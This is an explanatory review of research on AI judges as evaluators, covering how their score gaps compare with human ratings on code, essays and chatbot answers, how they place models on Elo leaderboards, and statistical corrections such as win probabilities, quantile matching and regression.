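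A perfect score is therefore the wrong standard for an AI evaluator. A fairer one is how well a single person does against the rest of the same panel. On SummEval, one expert correlated with the other two at 0.76 on average across the four qualities, compared with 0.55 for the AI judge against all three. On relevance they were level, at 0.59 and 0.60. (The experts had the benefit of seeing one another's scores.)

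Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If people rate isolated cases too close to the middle of the scale, the gaps between their average ratings will be consistently too small, even with a thousand people. Averaging also can't remove a shared habit of reporting the square root of what one feels.

When raters use private units, their scores need adjusting before they are averaged, because the people with the largest units count the most in a plain mean of dollar awards. Logarithms, medians and standardised scores all reduce this effect but discard the original unit. Standardising each rater's scores, for example, shows whether a gap was large for that rater but not whether it was large in absolute terms.

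An average can also misrepresent every rater's opinion. Averaging all eight SummEval raters would give each summary a single score that combines two almost unrelated sets of opinions. Annotators using the HelpSteer2-Preference scale could not choose zero, so an average of zero means that they disagreed about which response was better. They may each have seen a slight difference or a large one, and you can only find out which by looking at the individual grades.

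## Do AI judges put the right distance between two outputs?

AI judges get distances wrong in both directions. On some tasks they score good and bad outputs further apart than people do, and on others closer together, even when their rankings are similar to people's. Direct evidence is scarce because most studies check only the ranking.

### Tidied-up code

The clearest case of exaggeration is in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, where the AI judge's score gaps were 2.8 times as large as a human rater's. The study compiled small C programs and used Ghidra, a decompiler, to turn the machine code back into C. Compiling discards names and comments, so the recovered code has labels such as "iVar1" where a programmer would have written "count". Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote each function with descriptive names and comments. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored both versions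 from 1 to 5 on four criteria, without labels showing which was which. The human rater, a volunteer who didn't know the study's hypotheses, scored 20 of the pairs.

| Criterion | Human, raw → rewritten | Judge, raw → rewritten | Judge's gap ÷ human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 2.05 → 4.60 | 1.10 → 4.65 | 1.4 |
| Structure | 3.65 → 4.25 | 3.15 → 4.50 | 2.3 |
| Comments | 1.45 → 4.90 | 1.00 → 4.85 | 1.1 |
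| Overall usefulness | 3.00 → 4.25 | 1.30 → 4.75 | 2.8 |

The judge and the volunteer disagreed about usefulness mostly on the raw code, which the judge scored 1.70 points lower. The judge scored the rewritten code 0.50 points higher than the volunteer did.

The figure of 2.8 applies only to the overall score. The judge's average gap across naming, structure and comments was 1.3 times the volunteer's. The judge and the volunteer seem to have combined these criteria differently. The volunteer gave the raw code 3.65 for structure and 3.00 overall. The judge gave it 3.15 for structure but 1.30 overall, close to what it gave for naming and comments. So they may have disagreed more about how much names and comments matter to the code's usefulness than about how much the code had improved.

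We can't tell whether the volunteer or the judge was more accurate. The volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering, which is the work this code is for, and nobody had validated the judge. The paper concludes only that at least one of them is wrong about the raw code. The judge and the rewriting model also come from the same developer, which might inflate the gap. The rank correlation of 0.77 is less impressive than it looks, because half of the 40 scores are for raw code and half for rewritten code, so a judge could get a high correlation just by telling the two kinds apart.

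### Harsh marks and squeezed marks

Essay marking provides much more data. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve AI judges mark 2,377 student essays three times each. The set combined 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked out of 1,000, with 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had marked every essay. One judge marked only the Portuguese essays because its provider withdrew access partway through. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

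The judges differed widely in harshness. On the ENEM essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing by correlation would have seen little difference between them. On the English essays, the gap between the highest and lowest judge averages was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the essay set, while the two trained raters' averages differed by at most 1%.

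If the same judge marks two essays, uniform harshness doesn't change the gap between them, but scale compression shrinks it. Suppose the human marks are 500 and 700, and a judge moves every mark halfway towards 600. It gives 550 and 650, so its average is right but its gap is 100 instead of 200. Adding the same number to every mark can't restore the gap.

A judge's harshness cancels out only when the same judge marks both essays. If the most lenient judge marks the 500-point essay and the harshest marks the 700-point one, the first gets 530 and the second gets 511, so the better essay scores lower. A new version of the same model can cause the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, so scores from before and after the update aren't comparable without a correction.

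For the same reason, a large difference between human and judge averages doesn't show that the judge's gaps are wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human and AI scores for customer-service calls handled by voice agents. The human average ranged from about 0.12 to about 6 times the judge's average, depending on the metric, but these ratios compare overall score levels and don't measure the gaps between outputs.

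Some of the judges' error doesn't cancel when one essay's mark is subtracted from another's. Sunkavalli divided the variation in the ENEM marks by source, and harshness accounted for 16.7% of it. Another 14.3% came from judges marking particular essays higher or lower than their usual harshness would predict. This second error has a standard deviation of about 59 points per essay, or about 83 points for the gap between two essays. The typical gap between two essays on the same topic is about 166 points in the judges' shared view. An individual judge's error on a gap is therefore typically about half the size of the gap itself, even when measured only against the other judges.

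### Compression that isn't there

The judges' ENEM marks also seemed heavily compressed. They averaged 62 points above the human marks on the weakest fifth of the essays and 216 points below them on the strongest fifth. Taken at face value, these figures mean the judges' gap between the two groups was 278 points smaller than the human gap.

But noise in the human marks can make an accurate judge appear to compress the scale, just as it distorted the slopes earlier. This happens through regression to the mean. A group of essays chosen for their high marks includes some that were marked too high by chance, and another marker is unlikely to repeat those errors. If three essays all deserve 600 and a human marker gives them 500, 600 and 700 by chance, a perfect judge will give all three 600 and seem 100 points too generous to the "weakest" and 100 points too harsh on the "strongest".

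Having two raters per essay solves the problem. Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first rater's marks, then measured how far the judges' marks were from the second rater's. The second rater's random errors are unrelated to the sorting, so they average out within each group. If the judges still mark the weak group too generously and the strong group too harshly, they are compressing the range of marks.

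Whether the judges compressed or stretched the scale depended on the essay set. All eleven compressed it on two of the four sets. The median slope, which is the change in the judges' distance from the second rater between weak and strong essays, was −0.72 points on a set with a five-point range and −3.28 on one with a twelve-point range. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, a set of long narratives, the judges stretched the scale, with a median slope of +2.04 points on a range of 25.

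As a placebo test, Sunkavalli put the first human rater in the judges' place and measured how far that rater's marks were from the second rater's. Sorting by the first rater's marks puts that rater's chance overestimates in the top group, so chance alone should make the first rater appear to stretch the scale, giving a positive slope. On the two sets where the judges compressed the scale, the human slopes were positive and the judges' slopes were negative, so noise in the human marks can't explain the judges' compression.

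The ENEM essays have no second rater, so the 278 points are an upper bound on the compression there. Sunkavalli planned the harshness analysis in advance, but not the compression analysis. The judges had to answer within 100 tokens (word fragments), which left no room to reason before giving a mark, and judges that reason first may use the scale differently.

### What a hundred marked essays can fix

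Sunkavalli then tested correcting each judge with a small sample of anchor essays marked by people. The table gives the judges' average error on 400 other ENEM essays, measured as the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight.

| Correction from 100 anchor essays | Error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Subtract the judge's average offset | 160 |
| Linear: correct the offset and the spread | 154 |
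| Equipercentile: match the whole distribution of marks | 178 |

Subtracting the offset matters a great deal when the mark itself has consequences. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed on the marks from the harshest of the cheap judges. Subtracting the offset reduced that to 10%, though the judge then passed 16% of essays that should have failed. Just ten anchor essays brought the average error down to 167.

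But subtracting the same offset from every score doesn't change the gaps between scores. Of the 37 points of improvement from the linear correction, 31 come from the offset. The other six come from adjusting the spread, which does change the gaps, but the study was too small to distinguish that improvement from chance. The most flexible correction did worse than the simple ones because 100 essays aren't enough to fit it.

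Most of the error remained after each correction. Part of it is noise in the human marks, and part is disagreement about individual essays, which no rule applied to the whole scale can remove. The same panel of judges also compressed the scale on some sets of essays and stretched it on another, so there is no reason to expect a correction to the spread of scores that was fitted to one kind of essay to suit another.

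### Scores that pile up near the top

AI judges of chatbot answers often give nearly everything the same high score. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample of 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, had scored from 0 to 1. The model gave exactly 0.85 to 61.0% of them. The reference scores came from GPT-5, so the comparison shows how far a weak judge departs from a stronger one, not from people, and it won't reveal any bias the two models share.

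The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.39, and the judge's scores had a standard deviation of 0.132, against 0.227 for the reference. For the two slopes discussed earlier, these figures imply that the judge's score rose by about 0.23 points for every extra point in the reference score, and the reference score rose by about 0.67 for every extra point in the judge's. Both slopes are below one because the scores agree so poorly, so they don't settle whether the judge compresses gaps or exaggerates them. The judge's narrower spread is better evidence of compression, since random noise in its scores would have widened the spread.

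Sood also paired the answers with one another, mostly across different prompts, and checked whether the judge and GPT-5 scored the same answer higher. Excluding pairs that the judge scored equally, they agreed on 73.6% of all pairs and on 82.0% of those with a large gap (more than 0.3) between GPT-5's scores. Sood's other statistics imply that the judge gave equal scores to about 40% of all pairs, and to about a third of those with a large gap between GPT-5's scores.

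Forty-nine comparisons between answers to the same prompt suggest that the judge detects large quality gaps but misses small ones. In 20 of them, one answer came from a deliberately unhelpful version of the model. The judge scored the two versions 0.543 apart on average and GPT-5 scored them 0.645 apart, so the judge kept 84% of the gap. In 15 others, the second answer came from a model with a different prompt. GPT-5 scored that answer 0.087 higher on average, whereas the judge scored it 0.007 lower and gave both answers the same score in 60% of the pairs. The samples are tiny, but the judge readily used the lower part of the scale when an answer was plainly bad.

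Sood concludes that such judges are more useful for comparing answers than for measuring them, and recommends using a small labelled sample to convert the gaps between their scores into win probabilities. This avoids relying on gaps that may be meaningless, but it treats a narrow win and a large one alike unless their win probabilities differ.

Large models also give bunched scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve judges on 5,000 prompts from a public preference dataset. Each prompt came with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges rated every answer separately, on a 1-to-5 scale and a 1-to-10 scale. On the 1-to-10 scale, the preferred answers often averaged above 8, but some of the largest judges gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

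The next table shows what a longer scale did for two of the judges. (The shares of ties and reversals follow from the published agreement rates with and without ties.)

| Judge and scale | Preferred answer scored higher | Tie | Rejected answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
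| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The longer scale broke many of the ties. For Llama, most of the broken ties went to the answer that GPT-4 preferred. For InternLM, they split almost evenly between that answer and the other one, so the extra grades created gaps without adding information. So a judge that uses more of its scale isn't necessarily measuring quality more finely.

GPT-4's preferences record only which answer was better, so the study can't rule out that both answers were good, differed only slightly, and deserved their high scores. It does show that the judges' scores are too coarse to register many differences that GPT-4 could detect. The scores are also unstable. Across ten sampled ratings of the same answer, even the steadiest judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

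One remedy is to calculate the score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible grade before it produces one. If a judge assigns 60% to grade 8 and 40% to grade 9, the probability-weighted score is 8.4. Another answer might get 8.1, even though the judge would most likely have given both an 8. Girrbach and colleagues found that, for most judges, these scores were at least as accurate as ordinary ratings. They also tried asking the judge whether the answer was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. Most of those scores were close to 0 or 1, so asking a yes-or-no question could replace bunched scores with polarised ones.

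### A ladder with known steps

In all of these studies the true gap is uncertain, because it comes from the judgments of people or another model. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, avoided this by building the gaps themselves. They wrote ten tasks with five requirements each, and a series of answers to each task in which every answer met all the requirements the previous one did and at least one more. The better answer in any pair was therefore known, and the number of extra requirements it met gave the size of the gap. Three open-weight models judged every pair in both orders.

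| Judge | Correct, one requirement apart | Correct, five requirements apart | Picked a winner, equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94% | 100% | 26% |

The last column covers pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same requirements, so the right verdict is a tie. Qwen2.5-14B's perfect scores are less impressive than they seem, because it declared a winner nearly every time, whether the answers were zero, one or five requirements apart. How often it declared a winner therefore carries almost no information about the size of the gap. Llama-3.1-8B did respond to larger gaps, but when the answers were equal, it nearly always chose the one in a particular position.

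The wording of the prompt also affected how large a gap had to be for the judge to detect it. A stricter prompt stopped Qwen2.5-32B from picking winners between equal answers, but when answers differed by one requirement, it also cut the rate at which the judge picked the better one from 94% to 50%. In the additional misses, the judge called a tie. A developer who saw only the results from the stricter prompt might conclude that the judge couldn't detect small differences, though it detected most of them with the other prompt.

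Usami and colleagues treat the ladder as secondary evidence because they used only ten tasks and didn't randomise the prompts. The ladder also doesn't test whether judges report gaps of the right size, because the judges gave only a winner or a tie. If a judge scored each of the same answers on a scale, we could see whether meeting five more requirements produced a larger gap than meeting one more. We should expect a gap exactly five times larger only if all the requirements matter equally.

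### Why the findings point both ways

Reports that AI judges compress the scale are common. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of AI scoring in medicine, cites earlier findings, mostly from summarisation, dialogue and instruction following, that judges avoid the ends of the scale. But they don't always avoid the same end. Scores for chatbot answers cluster near the top. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested whether judges could tell how relevant a passage was to a search query. The judges often narrowed the range from the bottom by grading irrelevant passages as marginally or moderately relevant, though they rarely gave them the top grade.

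*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that AI judges gave far fewer high grades than humans did to a collection of essays by learners of English. The top two of five levels held 36.3% of the human grades, while none of the five judges in the main comparison put more than 4.2% of its grades there. Harshness could explain much of this gap, because lowering every score also leaves fewer in the top levels. Rounding widened it, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. The gap was smaller for Perplexity's Decider, which put 10.7% of its grades in the top two levels. Decider returns a probability for each permitted grade and writes no text. When the researchers used its probability-weighted average grade instead of its most probable one, it matched the human grades about as often as individual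 raters matched their colleagues (51.0% against 51.4%).

The size of the contrast might explain part of the conflict. Raw decompiled code looks very different from code with sensible names and comments, and the judge scored the two versions 3.45 points apart, where the largest possible gap was 4. The deliberately unhelpful answers in Sood's sample also received much lower scores, while subtler differences often didn't show up in the scores. Perhaps judges use most of the scale for obvious differences and hardly any of it for subtle ones. But the essay results don't fit this explanation well, because on two of the English sets the judges scored even the weakest and strongest essays too close together.

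What people value in the task also matters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that judges' scores were less spread out than human scores on subjective criteria, but stayed fairly close to human scores on task quality, the only objective criterion. With only one objective criterion tested, this pattern may not hold for others. A judge can also exaggerate a gap by giving too much weight to something people value less, as may have happened with the names and comments in the decompiled code.

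*DSArena* (2026), which compares AI agents that analyse data, provides another possible example. In 500 comparisons, people chose the analysis that had made more tool calls (requests to run code or use other software) 60.6% of the time, and three AI judges chose it 67.9% of the time on average. For the analysis that had produced more files, the figures were 64.9% and 71.7%. Both groups tended to reject the faster analysis, the judges more often. These percentages imply Bradley-Terry gaps about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large for the judges as for people. The judges may have rated the differences as larger, or they may have agreed with one another more. Human votes come from many people whose tastes differ, which pulls the percentages towards 50%, so judges with more similar tastes would produce more lopsided votes even if they perceived the same gap.

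*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compares averages instead of votes. An AI judge gave an average of 3.85 to work that people had produced with GPT-family models and 3.56 to work produced with Claude-family models, a gap of 0.29. Three human raters gave averages of 3.52 and 3.40, a gap of 0.12. With so few raters and such small gaps, chance could account for the difference.

Changing the scoring scale can change the results even when the outputs stay the same. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) found that Llama and Qwen models scoring summaries were highly sensitive to the range of numbers they could use. Adjusting the probabilities of those numbers improved the rank correlation with human scores by a relative 11.7% at most. Rank correlation ignores the distance between scores, so this improvement doesn't show whether the gaps became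 more accurate.

None of these studies isolates the cause, because the code study and the chatbot studies differ in the judge, the scale, the prompt, the range of quality and the reference. Researchers would need to change one of these factors at a time while keeping the same outputs and a reliable set of human-rated gaps. Until someone does, we can't tell whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would still exaggerate the improvement in the decompiled code if it used a scale from 0 to 100, or whether a panel of experienced reverse engineers would agree that the improvement was that large.

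## How far apart do AI judges place whole models, and can the distance be corrected?

AI judges usually rank whole models in nearly the same order as people do, but they tend to place them too far apart. Judges often bunch their scores together, but leaderboards usually discard the scores and record only who won each comparison, so the bunching doesn't bring the models closer. A correction with a single adjustable number removes more than half of the error. It doesn't help when a judge prefers different models from the ones people prefer.

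### From verdicts to Elo ratings

Leaderboards such as LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, compare models through battles. Two models answer the same prompt, and a person or an AI judge picks the better answer or calls a tie. The analyst records a win as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as 0.5, then fits the Bradley-Terry model to get each model's quality score, r. An Elo rating, a format borrowed from chess, is the same score in different units:

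Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × r

One unit of r is about 174 Elo points. The 1500 is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings mean anything. A model has a 64% chance of winning a battle against one rated 100 points lower, a 76% chance if the gap is 200 points, and a 91% chance if it is 400.

If there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 battles, the logarithm of its odds of winning, ln(64/36), is 0.575, which equals 100 Elo points. With more models, the fit also estimates the distance between models that were never compared directly. For example, if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of their battles.

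### The right order and the wrong distances

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, measured how wrong these distances can be. They had eight open-weight judges (models anyone can download and run) each decide about 25,000 LMArena battles among 55 models, so each model appeared roughly 900 times per judge. The judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the researchers averaged the six differences to get a score gap, s. Judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so the researchers repeated every battle with the answers swapped and averaged the two gaps.

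They began with the usual method, which records only the winner, and counted a tie if the judge's preference changed with the order of the answers. Then they treated each model in turn as a newcomer. They rated the other 54 models from the judge's verdicts, rated the newcomer from its battles against them, and compared that rating with the newcomer's rating from human votes.

The judges ranked the models well, with rank correlations of 0.868 to 0.976 with the human leaderboard. But each judge's ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points. The judge with the highest rank correlation had the second-largest error, 55.9 points, so a judge that ranks models well may still misjudge the distances between them.

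On average, the judges rated the weakest quarter of models 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high, so they overstated the gap between the two groups by about 100 points. An error of that size turns a 200-point gap in human ratings into a 300-point gap, and raises the stronger model's predicted win rate from 76% to 85%.

Collecting more verdicts reduces the error only up to a point. As the number of battles per model rose from 5 to 200, the median judge's error fell from 123 points to 47. With the full set of about 455 battles per model, the average error was still 45.9 points.

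### Counting a narrow win as a narrow win

Kargi and Salinas blame the practice of recording only the winner. If a judge scores one pair of answers 9 and 8 and another pair 8 and 2, both count as one full win. But people are more likely to agree with the judge when the gap is larger. When both the judge and the human voter picked a winner, they agreed 53% of the time at the smallest score gaps and 85% of the time when the gap was above 4 points. Gaps were also smaller between strong models, with a median of about 0.61 points when both came from the top quarter, compared with about 1.54 between strong and weak models.

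Their correction replaces each win or loss with a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1+exp(-beta*s))

Beta controls how much each point of the score gap counts. The researchers choose the value that best predicts human votes, using only battles where the person picked a winner and the newcomer wasn't involved. If beta is 0.5, a gap of 1 counts as a 0.62 win and a gap of 6 as a 0.95 win. The rest of the Elo calculation stays the same.

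For example, two models might each win nine battles out of ten against the same opponent, the first by 1 point each time and the second by 6, and each lose the remaining battle by 1 point. Counting wins puts both models 382 Elo points above the opponent. With beta at 0.5, the correction puts the first model 69 Elo points above the opponent and the second 372.

| Judge | Rank correlation, wins only | Error, wins only | Fitted beta | Error, corrected |
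|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.943 | 63.4 | 0.36 | 17.1 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.976 | 55.9 | 0.54 | 15.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.926 | 48.2 | 0.38 | 21.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.968 | 47.4 | 0.58 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.967 | 46.0 | 0.60 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.868 | 43.9 | 0.41 | 24.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.956 | 34.5 | 0.46 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.968 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 16.7 |

The correction cut the mean error across the judges from 45.9 to 17.9 points and changed no judge's rank correlation by more than 0.012. It slightly overshoots, placing the weakest quarter of models 12 points too high and the strongest quarter 24 points too low. The distance between them is now 36 points too short, whereas before the correction it was 100 points too long.

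Fitting beta takes little human data. In a test with three judges, fitting it to human votes on battles among five models gave an average error of 19.2 points, compared with 17.8 for 44 models. But the right beta depends on the scoring scale. When the researchers changed the range from 1–10 to 0–100, the best values fell from around 0.5 to around 0.04.

### Why were the distances too long?

The results support the correction better than they support the explanation for it. In an appendix, Kargi and Salinas ignored the score gaps and counted every win as 0.75 and every loss as 0.25. The mean error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for the version of their method they used in this comparison. The fixed values did better for five of the eight judges.

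They say they picked 0.75 in hindsight, after trying five values to see which gave the smallest error. The choice matters because a constant of 0.95 would have left an error of 35.4. But human votes would probably have led to nearly the same choice. The constant that best predicts the votes is the share of battles in which the judge and the voter pick the same winner, which was between 71.9% and 77.5% for these judges.

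So most of the improvement seems to come from treating a judge's verdict as uncertain. The size of the score gap predicts agreement in individual battles, but much of that information apparently averages out over hundreds of battles. Gap size should matter more when two models win equally often but by very different margins, as in the example above.

AI judges may also place models further apart than people do because individual human votes are very noisy. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, decided 200 battles themselves, and their agreement with other people's votes had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The eight judges in the Elo study scored between 0.147 and 0.231 against human votes. As with the DSArena votes, noise pulls human win rates towards 50%, so a less noisy judge can place models further apart even if its judgments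 don't reflect a larger difference in quality.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found direct evidence that judges can be steadier than voters. They had five AI judges decide 4,000 LMArena battles that people had already voted on. For two of the judges, 25 verdicts were enough to identify the model that people preferred in 22 of 23 pairs. For eight of the pairs, it took 50 or more human votes.

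Kargi and Salinas's committee experiment also fits this account. A majority vote filters out random disagreement, so we should expect it to improve the ranking of models but exaggerate the distances between them. Taking the most common verdict of all eight judges raised the rank correlation from 0.936 to 0.958, but it also raised the average error from 47.6 points for a single judge to 56.0. The uncertainty ranges overlap, however. Averaging the judges' corrected probabilities instead reduced the average error to 15.9 points.

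Ties may also contribute. People called a tie in about 40% of the battles. If the better model won 42% of all battles and lost 18%, counting ties as half-wins would give it a 62% win rate and an 85-point lead. A judge with the same preferences that never called a tie might give it a 70% win rate and a 147-point lead. Ties can't explain everything, since the judges' own tie rates ranged from 13% to 47%.

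On any of these accounts, "too far apart" means that the judges' gaps between models are too large to predict accurately how often people will vote for each one. The judges may still have been right about how much better the strong models' answers were. The human leaderboard can't show whether they were, because it records only which answer people chose, not how much better they thought it was.

### What happens on a different set of battles

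A developer would want to fit the correction once and reuse it. Kargi and Salinas tested this on LMArena 140K, a collection with newer models, and on ComparIA, a French-language arena run by the French government. For five of the judges, reusing the old beta worked nearly as well as fitting a new one. Reusing it raised the average error from 23.0 to 23.9 points on the newer models and from 32.0 to 32.3 on the French battles.

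Those figures leave out the two Qwen judges, for which the method partly failed in French. Their score gaps said almost nothing about whether a French voter would agree, so the fitted beta dropped to 0.13 and 0.14. At 0.14, even a gap of 6 counts as only a 70% win. The average error still fell, from 82.9 to 47.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 62.4 to 49.7 for Qwen3-32B. But their rank correlations fell as well, from 0.845 to 0.660 and from 0.808 to 0.577. Squeezing every rating towards the middle reduces the average error even when it scrambles the order. (When beta is this small, a model's rating depends mostly on its average score gap, so gaps that contain little information can easily reorder the models.)

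Developers can catch some of these failures early, without human votes, by swapping the order of the answers. Qwen3-32B reversed its preference in 46.8% of the French battles after a swap. Qwen3.5-27B was steadier, so only a comparison with human votes would have shown that its gaps were uninformative.

The study's margins of error were more fragile than beta. To put a range around a new model's rating, the researchers used conformal prediction, which bases the width of the range on the size of past errors. For each model with a human rating, they divided the size of the judge's error by a standard error, estimated by resampling that model's battles. They then chose a multiplier that was at least as large as this ratio for about 90% of the models, and applied it to the new model's standard error. If the multiplier is 4 and the standard error is 10 points, the range extends 40 points either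 side of the rating. It should contain the human rating 90% of the time, provided the new model resembles the earlier ones.

Within the original collection, the ranges worked, and the correction cut their median width from 132–261 points to 74–143 points, depending on the judge. But when the researchers reused the multiplier on other collections, ranges that should have contained 90% of the human ratings contained only 71.2% on LMArena 140K and 82.4% on ComparIA. Recalculating the multiplier for each new collection raised both figures above 90%, but this requires human ratings for some of the models in that collection.

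Accuracy also depends on how much data there is. JudgeArena, an open-source program for running AI judges, uses the same formula with beta fixed at 0.3. Lushtaku and colleagues used it to rate 20 closely matched models from 2,000 battles, and the ratings were off by 54 points on average. That error is too large for ranking such models, since a 54-point lead means only a 58% win rate. Converting score gaps into probabilities still beat counting wins. The main cause of the error is probably the small sample rather than the fixed beta, because 0.3 is within the range of best values (0.28 to 0.43) that Kargi and Salinas found for three judges giving a single overall score from 0 to 10.

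### Other corrections and what they need

Other methods correct win rates or the scores of individual answers. Lee and colleagues also applied their correction for a judge's two error rates, discussed earlier, to LMArena battles. The uncorrected win rates from three other judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were biased, and correcting them using human labels on a tenth of the battles brought the average bias close to zero.

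The cheapest method needs no human labels. It replaces the judge's most likely grade with the mean of its distribution over the possible grades, which is the probability-weighted score from the previous section. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The mean picked the preferred answer more often in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset.

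Much of the advantage comes from breaking ties. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers separately, its top choices tied on 35% of the pairs in one benchmark, and the better answer had the higher mean in 69% of those ties. The means also matched the strength of human preferences more closely. On MT-Bench, where several people had judged many of the pairs, the researchers measured the squared difference between the judge's preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average human preference. Using the mean instead of the top choice reduced this difference from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama.

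This method needs access to the judge's probabilities. It works best when the judge scores without writing out its reasoning first, because reasoning tends to concentrate the probability on one score. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the distribution was 0.103 of the scale without reasoning and 0.039 with it. The mean also can't correct for a harsh judge, because it uses no information about the human scale.

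Regression fits a judge's output directly to human scores. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) had a judge write an evaluation and give a score. They converted the evaluation into a list of numbers, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the human score from those numbers and the judge's score. Training on 859 human-rated summaries reduced the mean squared error of a judge called Prometheus from 6.346 to 2.626 on a seven-point scale, but its rank correlation with the human scores fell from 0.315 to 0.292. On a dataset of chatbot answers, both measures improved.

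The large drop in error is less impressive than it looks, because most of it probably came from moving the judge's scores to the right general level. The corrected scores had a correlation of only 0.323 with the human scores. If the regression fitted well, that implies that giving every summary the average human score would have produced an error of about 2.9. Regression also shrinks the gaps between scores when the judge is unreliable, because predictions near the average minimise the squared error. With a correlation of 0.323, the predicted scores would be only about a third as spread out as the human scores.

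Quantile matching preserves the spread by replacing each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. If 30% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 30% of human scores are 2 or lower, a 3 becomes a 2. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared a version of this method with 16 others, using four judges and five datasets with five-point human ratings. The quantile method ranked first overall and cut the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points. Rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494.

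The same basic method did worse than simple corrections on the Brazilian essays, where it had 100 marked essays to cover a 1,000-point scale. There is much less to estimate on a five-point scale. For methods that learn from labels as they arrive, stopping after 200 labels typically gave an error only 5% to 6% above the method's lowest error at any point.

Quantile matching has the opposite weakness to regression. If a judge scored answers at random, regression would give nearly all of them the average score, while quantile matching would give them the same spread as human scores. The gaps from quantile matching would then be the right size on average but fall between the wrong pairs of answers.

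It also needs human labels for every task. None of the methods that Subasic and colleagues tested worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each prompt has its own marking criteria. A score of 3 may be too high on one prompt and too low on another, so no single conversion rule works for both.

In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a judge's hidden score as a multiple of the human one plus a term for features such as length or formatting. They estimate both parts from a small set of human ratings. If a judge rewards length more than people do, the length term can remove the excess, which multiplying all scores by the same factor cannot do. The correction covers only the features that the analyst chose to measure.

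| Correction | Human labels | What else it needs | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn score gaps into win probabilities | Votes on some battles | Scores for both answers | Usually small |
| Use the mean of the score distribution | None | The judge's probabilities | Breaks ties and may reorder answers |
| Regression on human scores | Hundreds to thousands, though 86 gave some benefit | The judge's written evaluation | May improve or worsen it |
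| Quantile matching | A hundred or two per task | Nothing | None, apart from new ties |
| Regression with extra features | A small set | Probabilities or repeated ratings, and the features | May reorder answers |

### How large a difference do people notice?

Researchers in machine translation had to interpret score differences long before AI judges became common. For years they relied on BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and they developed an intuition for how many points indicated a real improvement. Newer metrics use neural networks trained on human ratings, and their scales differ so much that this intuition no longer applies.

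*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that the difference between two translation systems' metric scores is a poor guide to the difference between their human scores. The same metric difference could go with a very wide range of human differences, and even when the metric difference was very large, people's scores often showed no significant difference.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, asked how large a metric difference has to be before people usually agree about which system is better. They used human ratings of 6,530 pairs of systems. For each size of difference, they took the 300 pairs closest to it, counted how often the metric and the human raters preferred the same system, and fitted a smooth curve to the results.

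| Agreement with people | BLEU | COMET-22 (neural) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never | 0.94 |

A difference of about half a point on COMET-22 was as reliable as a difference of more than two points on BLEU. No BLEU difference was large enough for 90% agreement, so converting one metric's scale to the other's can't make them equally reliable.

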